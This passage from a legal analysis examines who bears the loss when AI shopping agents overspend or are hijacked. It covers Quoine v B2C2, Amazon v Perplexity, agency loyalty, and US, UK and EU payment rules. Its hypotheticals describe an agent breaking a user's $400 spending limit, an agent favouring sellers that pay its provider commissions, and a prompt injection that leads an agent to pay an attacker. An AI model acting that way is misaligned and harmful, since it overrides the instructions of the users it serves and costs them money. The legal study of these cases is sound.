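Drafters in Europe are building on the Model Law. The European Law Institute, an independent legal research body, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that businesses could put in their contracts, though the Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

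### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistakes in contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program did about 98 percent of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders could find a price. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer obtain prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin for each other.

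By April 19 few orders remained. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two traders might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from the trading firm B2C2. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the firm's program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a better one.

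The programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of the exchange's terms, under which completed trades were irreversible.

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore a court may also do so if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

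Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he wrote the program to exploit such a mistake. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades, so that the test would also cover a programmer who discovered a fault later and let the program run to profit from it. They found that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm, and had not foreseen the series of failures that led to the trades. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

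The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The two traders had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. The ticket buyer made a similar mistake by assuming that the AI agent would obey the limit.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen himself emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it unjust for B2C2 to keep the windfall when nobody had relied on the trades in the meantime.

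The majority's approach gives traders certainty. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. If a court could undo any trade that later looked unreasonable, traders would not know which of their completed trades would stand.

The majority's reasoning depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. A court can trace such a program's trade to the rule that produced it, and then to the person who wrote the rule. But no one wrote a rule telling the AI agent to buy seats for $1,900. Engineers trained the model, the provider's staff probably gave it general instructions, and the user asked for tickets, but none of them knew about the resale site. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but the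 appeal did not require the court to decide how.

Suppose a store lists a $4,000 laptop for $40 by mistake, and an AI agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error before buying ten of them. Under the majority's test, the store might have no remedy, because no person on the buyer's side knew about the mistake. Under Mance's test, the store could cancel the sale, because any reasonable shopper would have known. The dissent adapts more easily to AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted what the software would do. It would not help the ticket buyer, however, because $1,900 was not an obvious error.

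The majority also rejected a suggestion that Quoine had acted as its traders' legal agent when it matched their orders. They compared the exchange to a messaging app, whose operator does not become a user's agent just because two users make a contract on it. An AI agent differs from a messaging app in that it chooses the seller and the price, so the comparison may be weaker if providers of AI agents try to use it.

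### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American ruling so far concerns access to a website, not payment. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which has an AI agent that can shop for the user. The agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025 under a federal computer crime statute and a similar California law.

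In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent from accessing Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court found continued access could be illegal, even with the user's permission, if the website had forbidden it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

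The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The appeals judges reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person, and that the AI agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help. They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

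Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the new issue as whether a developer is responsible for access by its AI agent. The judges answered no, but only on these facts and at a preliminary stage. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its AI agent does, or whether a provider might control an AI agent so closely that the provider itself gains access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) also stresses the ruling's limits. Amazon can still restrict AI agents through the terms its customers accept, so a customer who uses one may be breaking their contract with Amazon.

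A provider in the ticket example would probably cite the case to argue that the user made the purchase. The user could reply that the case was about entering a computer, and that the instructions to the browser came from the provider's servers.

### Whether a provider owes its user loyalty

Suppose the resale site pays the provider a 5 percent commission, so the provider earns $20 if the AI agent spends $400 and $95 if it spends $1,900. Under the Restatement, a provider that is the user's legal agent may not take that commission without the user's consent, which is valid only if the provider disclosed the important facts and dealt fairly. A principal can often recover a secret commission without proving that it influenced the decision. This right would be valuable to users, who may be unable to show why a model chose one seller over another.

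But a duty of loyalty arises from an agreement to act for the user under the user's control, not from taking merchants' money, so the commission is a breach only if that agreement exists. A company that merely supplies a shopping tool can take commissions, as price comparison websites do, so long as it doesn't deceive its customers or break its contract with them. A provider could even point to the commission as a sign that it was working for the merchants.

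Providers describe their products in ways that support both sides. Perplexity said that its AI agent performs tasks at the user's direction, and Amazon quoted Perplexity as saying that it "behaves like an efficient human shopper". But in court, Perplexity called the AI agent "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. The case for a duty of loyalty seems strongest when a provider offers to choose among sellers for the user and controls how its AI agent ranks them. It is weak when a user runs a general-purpose model with their own instructions.

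An AI agent could follow the user's instructions, including a spending limit, and still put its provider's interests above the user's. For example, it could buy seats for $395 from a site that pays the provider a commission when another site had equally good seats for $310. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought carefully about how to make an AI agent do what it is told and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the interests of third parties. Both are central to agency law.

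Even if courts recognized the duty, providers might satisfy it through disclosure. The Restatement allows a principal to consent in advance to a type of transaction that they can expect in the ordinary course, so a clear notice about commissions might be enough, but a vague sentence deep in the terms of service probably would not be. Disclosure would not be enough under Senator Warner's draft bill, because no contract could waive the bill's duties on financial accounts.

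### What ruling would settle the question

Before the Amazon appeal, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that courts had not yet applied agency law to autonomous AI systems, and the judges did not have to do so to decide the appeal. A decisive case would resemble the ticket example, with a provider that refused to pay. The court would have to decide whether the user owed the seller the full price and whether the provider had agreed to act as the user's legal agent.

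A court that again ruled that an AI agent is a tool would also have to decide whose tool it is. The user gives the instructions, but the provider usually runs the software on its own servers and can change how it behaves. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes people responsible for the tools they use, and Article 7 of the Model Law refers to the person who "uses the system". Both most naturally describe the user, though a court could find that a provider with enough control was also using the system.

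In the United States, contract and agency are mainly matters of state law, so the most authoritative ruling would come from a state's highest court and would bind only that state. Such a ruling may take a long time, because few people will sue over $1,500 and many consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which creates no precedent. Two businesses fighting over a large automated order are more likely to take a case to judgment, but the court might decide it on the contract they had negotiated, without deciding what a provider owes an ordinary user.

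## Who bears the loss under United States payment law

A user who owes the resale site $1,900 may still be able to get the money back from a bank or card issuer. That depends on how the AI agent paid, because different laws govern debit cards and bank transfers, credit cards, business wires, and stablecoins. The user probably bears the full $1,900 in all four cases, but the reasons and the chances of a refund differ.

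| How the AI agent paid | Most likely result | If the user wins the main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card or bank transfer | User bears $1,900 | User bears $0 to $500 and the bank bears the rest |
| Credit card | User bears $1,900 | User bears at most $50, or nothing if the issuer reverses the charge |
| Wire from a business account | Business bears $1,900 | Bank refunds $1,900 |
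| Stablecoin from a self-custodied wallet | User bears $1,900 | No bank or card issuer exists to refund it |

These figures exclude both the value of the tickets, for which the user was willing to pay $400, and any claim against the provider.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and transfers through the Automated Clearing House. Under section 1005.2(m) of the regulation, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

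Even then, the transfer falls outside the definition if the consumer furnished that person with the "access device", a card, PIN, code or other means of starting a payment. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), part of the official commentary, applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If a father lends his daughter a debit card to spend $400 and she spends $1,900, he bears the whole amount. If the same rule applies to an AI agent, the ticket buyer also bears the whole loss.

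The buyer also has trouble with the third condition, that the consumer received no benefit. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, the article behind Dickinson Bradshaw's warning to banks, points out that consumers will have difficulty showing this. The ticket buyer received two genuine seats at a concert they wanted to attend, and the definition does not split a payment into a wanted $400 and an unwanted $1,500. A user whose AI agent had sent $1,900 to the wrong person would have a much better case.

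If the user did prove that the payment was unauthorized, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of the regulation), would limit the user's loss. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft bears at most $50. A consumer who waits longer bears at most $500. In the CFPB's example, a thief steals a card on Monday, then takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. If the consumer knew of the theft on Monday but reported it on Friday, they bear $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second.

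A separate deadline falls 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows the transfer. A consumer who misses it can lose any amount that leaves the account after the 60 days, if the bank establishes that an earlier report would have prevented the loss.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes the two-day period as starting when the consumer discovers the transfer, but under the regulation it starts when the consumer learns that the access device is lost or stolen. When an AI agent overspends, nobody has lost or stolen a card. A user who established that the $1,900 payment was unauthorized and reported it within the 60 days might therefore owe nothing.

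In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized. This burden matters little when everyone agrees that the user gave the AI agent a card, but it could matter a great deal when the bank cannot tell who was using the account. Mills (2026), in the October Axios report *Scoop*, describes a bank executive who struggles to tell whether a customer authorized an AI agent or the agent gained access on its own.

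### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 or the amount spent before the cardholder notified the issuer, whichever is lower. The issuer has the burden of proof. Use is unauthorized only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

The ticket buyer's AI agent had no actual authority to spend $1,900, and the explicit limit makes implied authority unlikely. But it may still have had apparent authority, since the user let it present the card. Goodwin thinks this test arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best.

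The benefit condition can also be strict. The Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a Citibank cardholder had accepted $25 a month for letting someone else use the account. He could not claim unauthorized use, even if a third person had made the charges, because he had benefited.

Credit cards offer a second ground for a refund. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, whereas with a debit card the money has already left the account. If the credit card dispute succeeds, the cardholder owes nothing, and Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss.

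The resale site, however, delivered the seats it had advertised. The user would have to argue that they never accepted the tickets, but Regulation Z also counts acceptance by the consumer's "designee", which might include an AI agent that downloaded them. Goodwin expects some consumers to present ordinary regret as this kind of dispute. The card networks' zero-liability promises cover unauthorized transactions, so whether they apply here still depends on whether this one was authorized.

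### Business wires

Regulation E protects only consumers and does not cover wire transfers. State law governs commercial payment orders and wires through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted in substantially identical form. For example, Article 4A would apply if a manager told a company's AI agent to spend at most $400 on tickets for a client and the agent wired $1,900 from the company's account.

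Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a code from a separate device and a telephone call before large transfers. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A judge decides whether the procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar customers use. An AI agent that holds the company's credentials will often pass the procedure, so the company bears the $1,900 loss.

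The company could recover the full amount if the bank had skipped the procedure and could not show that the company had authorized the order in some other way. A bank also cannot hold a customer to an unauthorized order if accepting it violated the customer's written instructions restricting which orders the bank may accept. If the company had told its bank in writing, and in good time, to reject payments above $400 from the AI agent, the bank would probably have to refund the $1,900. A limit that appears only in the AI agent's instructions does not bind the bank.

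### Stablecoins

A payment from a self-custodied wallet involves no bank or card issuer. Regulation E places its duties on institutions that hold consumers' accounts or issue access devices, so the ticket buyer has no one from whom to claim a statutory refund. The buyer loses the $1,900 unless the seller or the provider pays it back.

The law is less clear when a company holds the stablecoins for the user. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretive rule on "emerging payment mechanisms". Under the rule, "funds" in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would have included stablecoins and other assets that people use like money, and Regulation E would have applied to some of the wallets and video game accounts that hold them. If a thief had emptied one of those wallets, the consumer would have had the same limits on liability as the owner of a stolen debit card.

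The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after the change of administration. The withdrawal left the Act unchanged, and a federal court in New York had already held in *Rider v. Uphold* (2023) that cryptocurrency can count as "funds". The proposed rule would have done little for the ticket buyer anyway, because the exclusion for furnished access devices would also have applied to stablecoins.

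The Consumer Bankers Association expects that AI agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new systems with fewer protections. A user might then lose the right to dispute a purchase without choosing or even noticing the change of payment method.

### Does handing credentials to an AI agent furnish them to a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and software is neither. The commentary's two examples, a family member and a co-worker, are both human. A consumer who gives a card to an AI agent could argue that they have not furnished it to a person, so the exclusion does not apply.

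But the definition of an unauthorized transfer also uses the word "person", requiring that "a person other than the consumer" initiated the transfer. If the AI agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held about Perplexity's under a different statute, then the user probably initiated the payment, so it was not unauthorized and the user bears the loss. If the provider initiated it, the provider counts as a person because it is an organization, but the user normally gave it the card, so the user bears the loss in that case too.

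The user has a better chance with the narrower argument that they never furnished the provider with an access device. Some providers never receive the card number or password, because the card network issues a token or software on the user's own computer fills in the payment page. A court could find that such a provider initiated the payment even though the user had furnished it with nothing. The bank would reply that a token is itself an access device and that the user arranged for the provider to have it.

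The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes, but it treats the access device exception as an unanswered "core question". Goodwin considers the question largely settled against the user. It does not explain how an AI agent could be a "person", but its conclusion is probably right for most commercial products because each has a company behind it.

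Consumer advocates rely more on the purpose of the law. The exclusion makes sense for human helpers because consumers can choose whom to trust, and because the bank cannot know what the consumer and the helper privately agreed. The point about private agreements applies just as well to AI agents, but the point about trust is weaker because few users can judge how reliably an AI agent will follow a spending limit. Even so, the National Consumer Law Center does not claim that current law settles the question.

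Another possibility is to make the provider pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney took this position at a banking conference in November. Regulation E already covers some companies that do not hold the consumer's account. Under section 1005.14, such a company takes on most of a bank's duties if it issues the consumer an access device for an account at a bank and has no agreement with that bank about that access. It is unsettled whether a login to a shopping assistant counts as an access device, and the section probably would not cover a provider that merely uses a card the consumer already had.

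Otherwise the user has to rely on contract, tort and agency law. The ticket buyer has a fairly good claim against the provider because the $400 limit was explicit. In a harder example from Goodwin, an AI agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user would have to argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Participants at the Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue such small claims.

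### When someone hijacks the AI agent

When an AI agent makes a mistake, it can be hard to show that the user received no benefit from the payment, because the user often still gets something for the money. This problem usually doesn't arise when an attacker hijacks the agent, because the user gets nothing.

The easiest case is a fake shopping assistant that a criminal built to collect card details. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The Bureau repeats this in its answers to common questions, which the bankers' association OBA summarizes in its *Reg E FAQs*. If the criminal took $1,900 by debit card, a user who reported promptly would bear at most $50 and the bank at least $1,850. The user's share could rise to $500 if they knew about the theft and waited to report it. The result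 is much the same if a thief steals the card details from an honest provider, because the user never furnished that thief with anything.

Lande asks whether the fraud rule could also cover honest mistakes. A consumer might argue that the provider tricked them into sharing their card by implying that the AI agent would never order 260 chicken nuggets. The argument seems weak unless the provider knew its claims were false or did not care whether they were true.

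Prompt injection is a harder case. An attacker hides text in a web page, and the AI agent treats it as an instruction and sends $1,900 to the attacker, who never sees the card. The bank could argue that the user bears the whole loss because the user furnished the card to the provider, whose AI agent made the payment. The user could answer that the attacker initiated the payment through the AI agent, in which case the user would bear almost none of the loss.

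Regulation E treats the closest human cases differently. If a scammer persuades a consumer to send money, the consumer generally gets no refund because they initiated the transfer. If the scammer persuades the consumer to reveal a password and uses it to send the money, the transfer is unauthorized. An AI agent that a web page has deceived looks like the first case, while one that an attacker fully controls looks more like the second.

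A credit card user has a somewhat better argument, and might pay no more than $50, because the attacker has no apparent authority of their own. A business that uses wires is in a worse position. If the order passed the security procedure, the business has to prove that the attacker did not get in through its employees, its systems or another source it controls. That is hard to prove when the attacker got in through an AI agent that the business installed itself. With a self-custodied wallet, the user again has no institution to ask for a refund.

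### What banks' new terms can change

Several large American banks have responded by restricting AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the two banks joined JPMorgan Chase in doing so in October. Bank of America said its limits would remain while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. Banks also have a commercial motive, since they have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. According to Mills, most banks now let, or plan to let, AI agents read account information but not move money.

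Banks have also changed their contracts. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo tells customers that it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if the customer had made them. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, which took effect on November 24 and treats an AI agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Song (2026) reports in a Korean-language article for Wikitree that Citibank's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the AI agent, and that PNC and Citizens have changed their terms as well.

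These clauses may change less for consumers than they appear to. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by agreement, and under Regulation E a contract can lower a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer but not raise it. If the exclusion for furnished access devices covers an AI agent that overspends, Wells Fargo's clause mostly repeats the law. If a thief steals credentials from an AI agent and the payment is unauthorized under the Act, Citibank's clause cannot take away the consumer's right to a refund.

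The clauses could still discourage customers from asking for money they are owed. On December 8, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

### What the Bureau or a court could decide

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could resolve most of the uncertainty by amending a few sentences of its commentary. It could state whether a consumer who gives credentials to an AI agent furnishes them to the agent's provider, and who bears the loss after a prompt injection. Banks would have good reason to follow the new text, because the Act protects them from liability when they rely in good faith on the Bureau's official interpretations.

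The Bureau has shown little interest in doing so. Venable's *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change* (2026) lists planned work on prepaid accounts and on consumers' access to their financial data, but nothing specifically on AI agents. The Bureau has also withdrawn many interpretive rules and guidance documents since 2025. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate changes to the law may be unnecessary and suggests that the industry write private rules that would bind banks, merchants and AI developers.

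A court may therefore have to decide first, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect litigation. The ticket purchase would be a poor test case because the buyer received the seats. In a better one, an AI agent would use a debit card to send money to a stranger, in breach of a recorded limit, and the user would report it at once. The judge would have to decide who initiated the payment and whether the user had furnished that person with the card.

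Consumers who win under the Act can recover their legal fees, so suing a bank over $1,900 is more practical than bringing an ordinary contract claim against a provider. But many account agreements require customers to arbitrate. That requirement would not apply to a state that sued a bank over its terms, so California's inquiry could produce a public ruling sooner than a customer's lawsuit.

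## Consent and liability for payments in the United Kingdom and the European Union

European and British law on bank payments has no direct counterpart to the American exclusion for furnished access devices. A user who gives an AI agent their card does not lose the right to a refund for that reason alone. Whether the user gets a refund depends mainly on whether they consented to the payment.

The rules come from the second Payment Services Directive, which the European Union adopted in 2015 and member states wrote into their own law. The United Kingdom did so in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the Union, so the two sets of rules are still very similar. Both are due for replacement or reform.

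### Consent and refunds

A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer gives consent in a form agreed with the bank, such as an approval in the bank's app, and may give it through the seller or a payment initiation service.

The rules do not specify how precise the consent has to be. In an ordinary purchase this hardly matters, because the payer sees the price. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the law firm Ashfords, points out that an AI agent turns a single instruction into a continuing mandate. For example, a company might tell an agent to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. It is hard to say whether the company's consent covers an invoice that the agent matched to the wrong order.

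If the payer did not consent to a payment, the bank must generally refund the whole amount by the end of the next business day. The payer has to report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest. When someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or password, the payer bears at most €50 of the cost in the European Union and £35 in Britain. The payer bears nothing if they could not have noticed the loss, theft or misappropriation before the payment. But a payer who acted fraudulently, or who failed to protect the card or password through gross negligence, can bear the entire cost.

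In the European Union, even a grossly negligent payer bears no loss if the bank did not require strong customer authentication. The United Kingdom gives this protection only where the rules required authentication. It also frees payers from losses on most online purchases unless they acted fraudulently, so gross negligence seldom decides British disputes over those purchases.

These rules help the ticket buyer in two ways that American debit card law does not. The bank cannot treat its record of a correct login or card number as automatic proof of consent. And the buyer does not have to show that they received no benefit, so having the concert seats does not defeat the claim.

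British credit cards come under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. A cardholder does not bear losses from another person's use of the account unless that person acted as the cardholder's legal agent or the law treats them as having done so. A user who persuades a court that the provider is their legal agent might therefore gain a claim against the provider but lose one against the card issuer.

### Strong customer authentication step by step

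Suppose a user buys €400 of tickets online without an AI agent. The seller's payment request travels through the card network to the user's bank, and the bank's app displays the amount and the seller's name. The user then supplies the two factors, perhaps a registered phone and either a PIN or a fingerprint. The bank's system generates a single-use code that works only for that amount and seller. If either changes, the user must approve the payment again.

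An AI agent has no fingerprint, and the bank registered the phone and the PIN to the user. If the user gave the agent the PIN and control of the phone, the two authentication factors would show only that the agent was present. Sharing them may also breach the user's duty to keep them safe, and the bank could then argue that the user was grossly negligent.

The link to an amount and a payee is harder to work around. When the user asks for two tickets at no more than €400, nobody knows the final price or the seller yet, so the bank cannot generate a code for "any seller, up to €400". It can wait until the AI agent has found seats and then ask the user to approve the total, but the user has to be available and the AI agent is no longer paying on its own.

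### Paying without a fresh approval

A provider that wants its AI agent to pay on its own must use payments for which the bank can skip these steps. European banks may skip them for online payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits, and for payments of up to €500 if fraud rates are low enough. They may also skip them for sellers on a list that the user has approved, and for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. A monthly subscription easily qualifies as a repeat payment, but a €1,900 payment to a resale site that the user has never heard of qualifies for none of these exemptions.

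Authentication applies when the payer initiates a payment. In a merchant-initiated payment, the merchant can charge a stored card later without new authentication if the payer authenticated when agreeing to the mandate. Hotels and car rental companies use this method for charges that arise after the customer has left.

Legislators are wary of the spread of merchant-initiated payments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text of the Union's planned Payment Services Regulation, refers to "abusive reliance" on this category and would limit it to payments that the merchant starts "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

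AI agents do not fit this condition well. If the agent is the user's tool, as the American judges held about Perplexity's, the user is arguably involved when it places an order, and the bank has to authenticate the user. If it isn't the user's tool, the merchant needs some other proof that the user agreed to pay. A mandate with one merchant also does not cover other merchants. A provider could avoid that problem by buying the tickets itself and charging the user under a single mandate, although this may affect whether it needs a license.

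A payer who authorized a merchant's charge without knowing the exact amount can still reclaim all of it within eight weeks if it was more than they could reasonably have expected. What counts as reasonable depends on the payer's past spending, the contract with the bank and the circumstances. A €1,900 charge under a €400 mandate seems to qualify. The bank might object that the €400 limit was a private matter between the user and the AI agent, and the wording of the rule does not clearly settle whether this matters.

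### The ticket purchase under European and British rules

The table gives the amounts in euros. The British results are the same in pounds unless it says otherwise.

| How the AI agent paid €1,900 | Was the payment authorized? | Who probably bears the €1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved the total in the bank's app | Yes | The user |
| The AI agent used a stored card and the bank did not authenticate anyone | Disputed | The bank if the user did not consent, otherwise the user |
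| The AI agent held the user's factors and passed authentication | Disputed | The user if they consented or, in the Union, were grossly negligent; otherwise mostly the bank |
| A merchant charged the card under a mandate with no fixed amount | Probably | The bank has to refund it if the amount was unreasonably high |

The stored card is the closest match to the original example. The user would argue that they consented to a payment of up to €400 and that the AI agent made a different payment. The bank would answer that the user chose to let the AI agent present the card and is bound by the agent's apparent authority. No reported decision in either system seems to have resolved this for an AI agent. The user still has a real argument, whereas a claim involving an American debit card would probably fail at the outset because the user furnished the access device.

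A refund from the bank does not cancel the contract with the seller. The sale probably binds the user, so the resale site could still demand its €1,900. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase would not help, because it excludes leisure events on a fixed date. The payment rules therefore help the user most when the AI agent has paid the wrong person, or when the user can return the goods.

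The provider's liability under payment law depends on its legal category. If it is licensed to offer a payment initiation service and its AI agent sends an unauthorized bank transfer, the user's bank has to refund the user. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the fault lay in the part of the payment that the provider controlled. A provider that supplied an equally faulty AI agent but only passed on a card token would have no duty under payment law to reimburse the bank.

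Hijacking is a simpler case than overspending. If a prompt injection makes the AI agent send €1,900 to an attacker, the user did not consent to that payment in any ordinary sense. The bank's best defense is that the user was grossly negligent, which under the Council's text means showing "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a PIN in readable form beside the card. Under that text, courts would consider how new and complex the fraud was, which favors the user, and whether the user ignored specific warnings from the bank. A bank that had told the user never to share codes with an AI agent would be in a better position.

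### The British government's consultation

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, ran its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) from July 14 to October 6. It acknowledges that the 2017 regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". In Question 15, it asks how the rules should adapt and whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating. It makes no proposal of its own on any of these.

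Authentication rules will probably change first. The UK government has committed to revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible rules based on outcomes. The Treasury accepts that the current standards reduced fraud but thinks they made paying too cumbersome. Under a flexible rule, a bank might accept one authenticated mandate with a spending limit instead of requiring approval for every purchase.

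Changes to the liability rules could take longer, because the Treasury is asking which requirements should stay in legislation and suggests that those establishing key consumer rights may remain there. The Authority could therefore allow AI agents to pay without fresh approval while the government is still deciding who bears the loss when an agent overspends. At present, a British bank that skips required authentication cannot make an honest customer bear the loss. If the new rules no longer require authentication for each payment by an AI agent, that protection would no longer apply, and the user would have to rely on the separate rule for online purchases.

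A less prominent proposal in the same document might help the ticket buyer more. The government wants to give payment initiation firms a legal right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments that can vary in amount and timing. Payments of this kind began in 2026 under a new industry scheme. If the bank enforces a £400 maximum, a £1,900 payment will fail even if the AI agent submits it. However, such a mandate suits regular payees better than an unknown ticket seller.

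David Heffron, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the consultation "a decisive shift" in how Britain regulates payment services. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) notes that the British approach differs considerably from the European one. The government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation by early December 2026.

### The analogy with push payment fraud

Until the government decides, lawyers are looking for existing rules that could apply by analogy. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that the British treatment of authorized push payment fraud might show how regulators would deal with an AI agent that exceeds its limit. In this type of fraud, the victim is tricked into consenting to the payment, so the ordinary refund rules do not apply.

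Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half. The victim's firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme covers domestic bank transfers but not card payments.

The analogy works fairly well for a hijacked AI agent. Suppose an attacker's web page tricks the agent into sending £1,900 to a British bank account. If the user's firm deducted £100, the user would bear that amount and each firm would bear £900. The recipient's firm opened the attacker's account and could have monitored it for fraud, so making that firm pay gives it a reason to monitor accounts. The main difficulty is that the scheme covers only payments where someone deceived the consumer, and in this case the attacker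 deceived a program.

The scheme works badly for the ticket purchase because it excludes ordinary disputes with honest sellers, and the resale site defrauded nobody and delivered what it sold. If regulators extended the scheme to cover the £1,500 overspend, the buyer's and seller's payment firms would each pay £750. The seller's firm would be paying for a proper sale, and the buyer's firm for the agent's breach of a limit the firm never saw. The AI agent's provider, which had the best chance of making the agent obey, would pay nothing. The £85,000 cap would make no difference, since few consumer purchases approach it.

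A version that split the cost between the user's bank and the provider would make more sense, at least if the bank knew the user's spending limit. Banks may soon learn the limit through their fraud checks. Freshfields observes that AI agents can generate payments within seconds in a pattern that existing systems treat as suspicious, and suggests that banks could take the user's original instruction into account. A bank that received the instruction to spend at most £400 could hardly claim afterward that it didn't know the limit. But such a rule would require legal power over providers that are not payment firms.

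### The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation

The Union's replacement for much of the 2015 Directive is nearly finished but not yet law. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, reached agreement in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the Regulation on May 5, 2026, by 50 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The committee's chair then wrote to the Council about the next stage, and the Council circulated the letter as *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026).

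The Council adopted its formal position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, according to its published voting results, which the payments practitioner Berryman cites in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament still has to hold a second reading. Berryman reports that in May the chair said she would recommend accepting the text without amendment.

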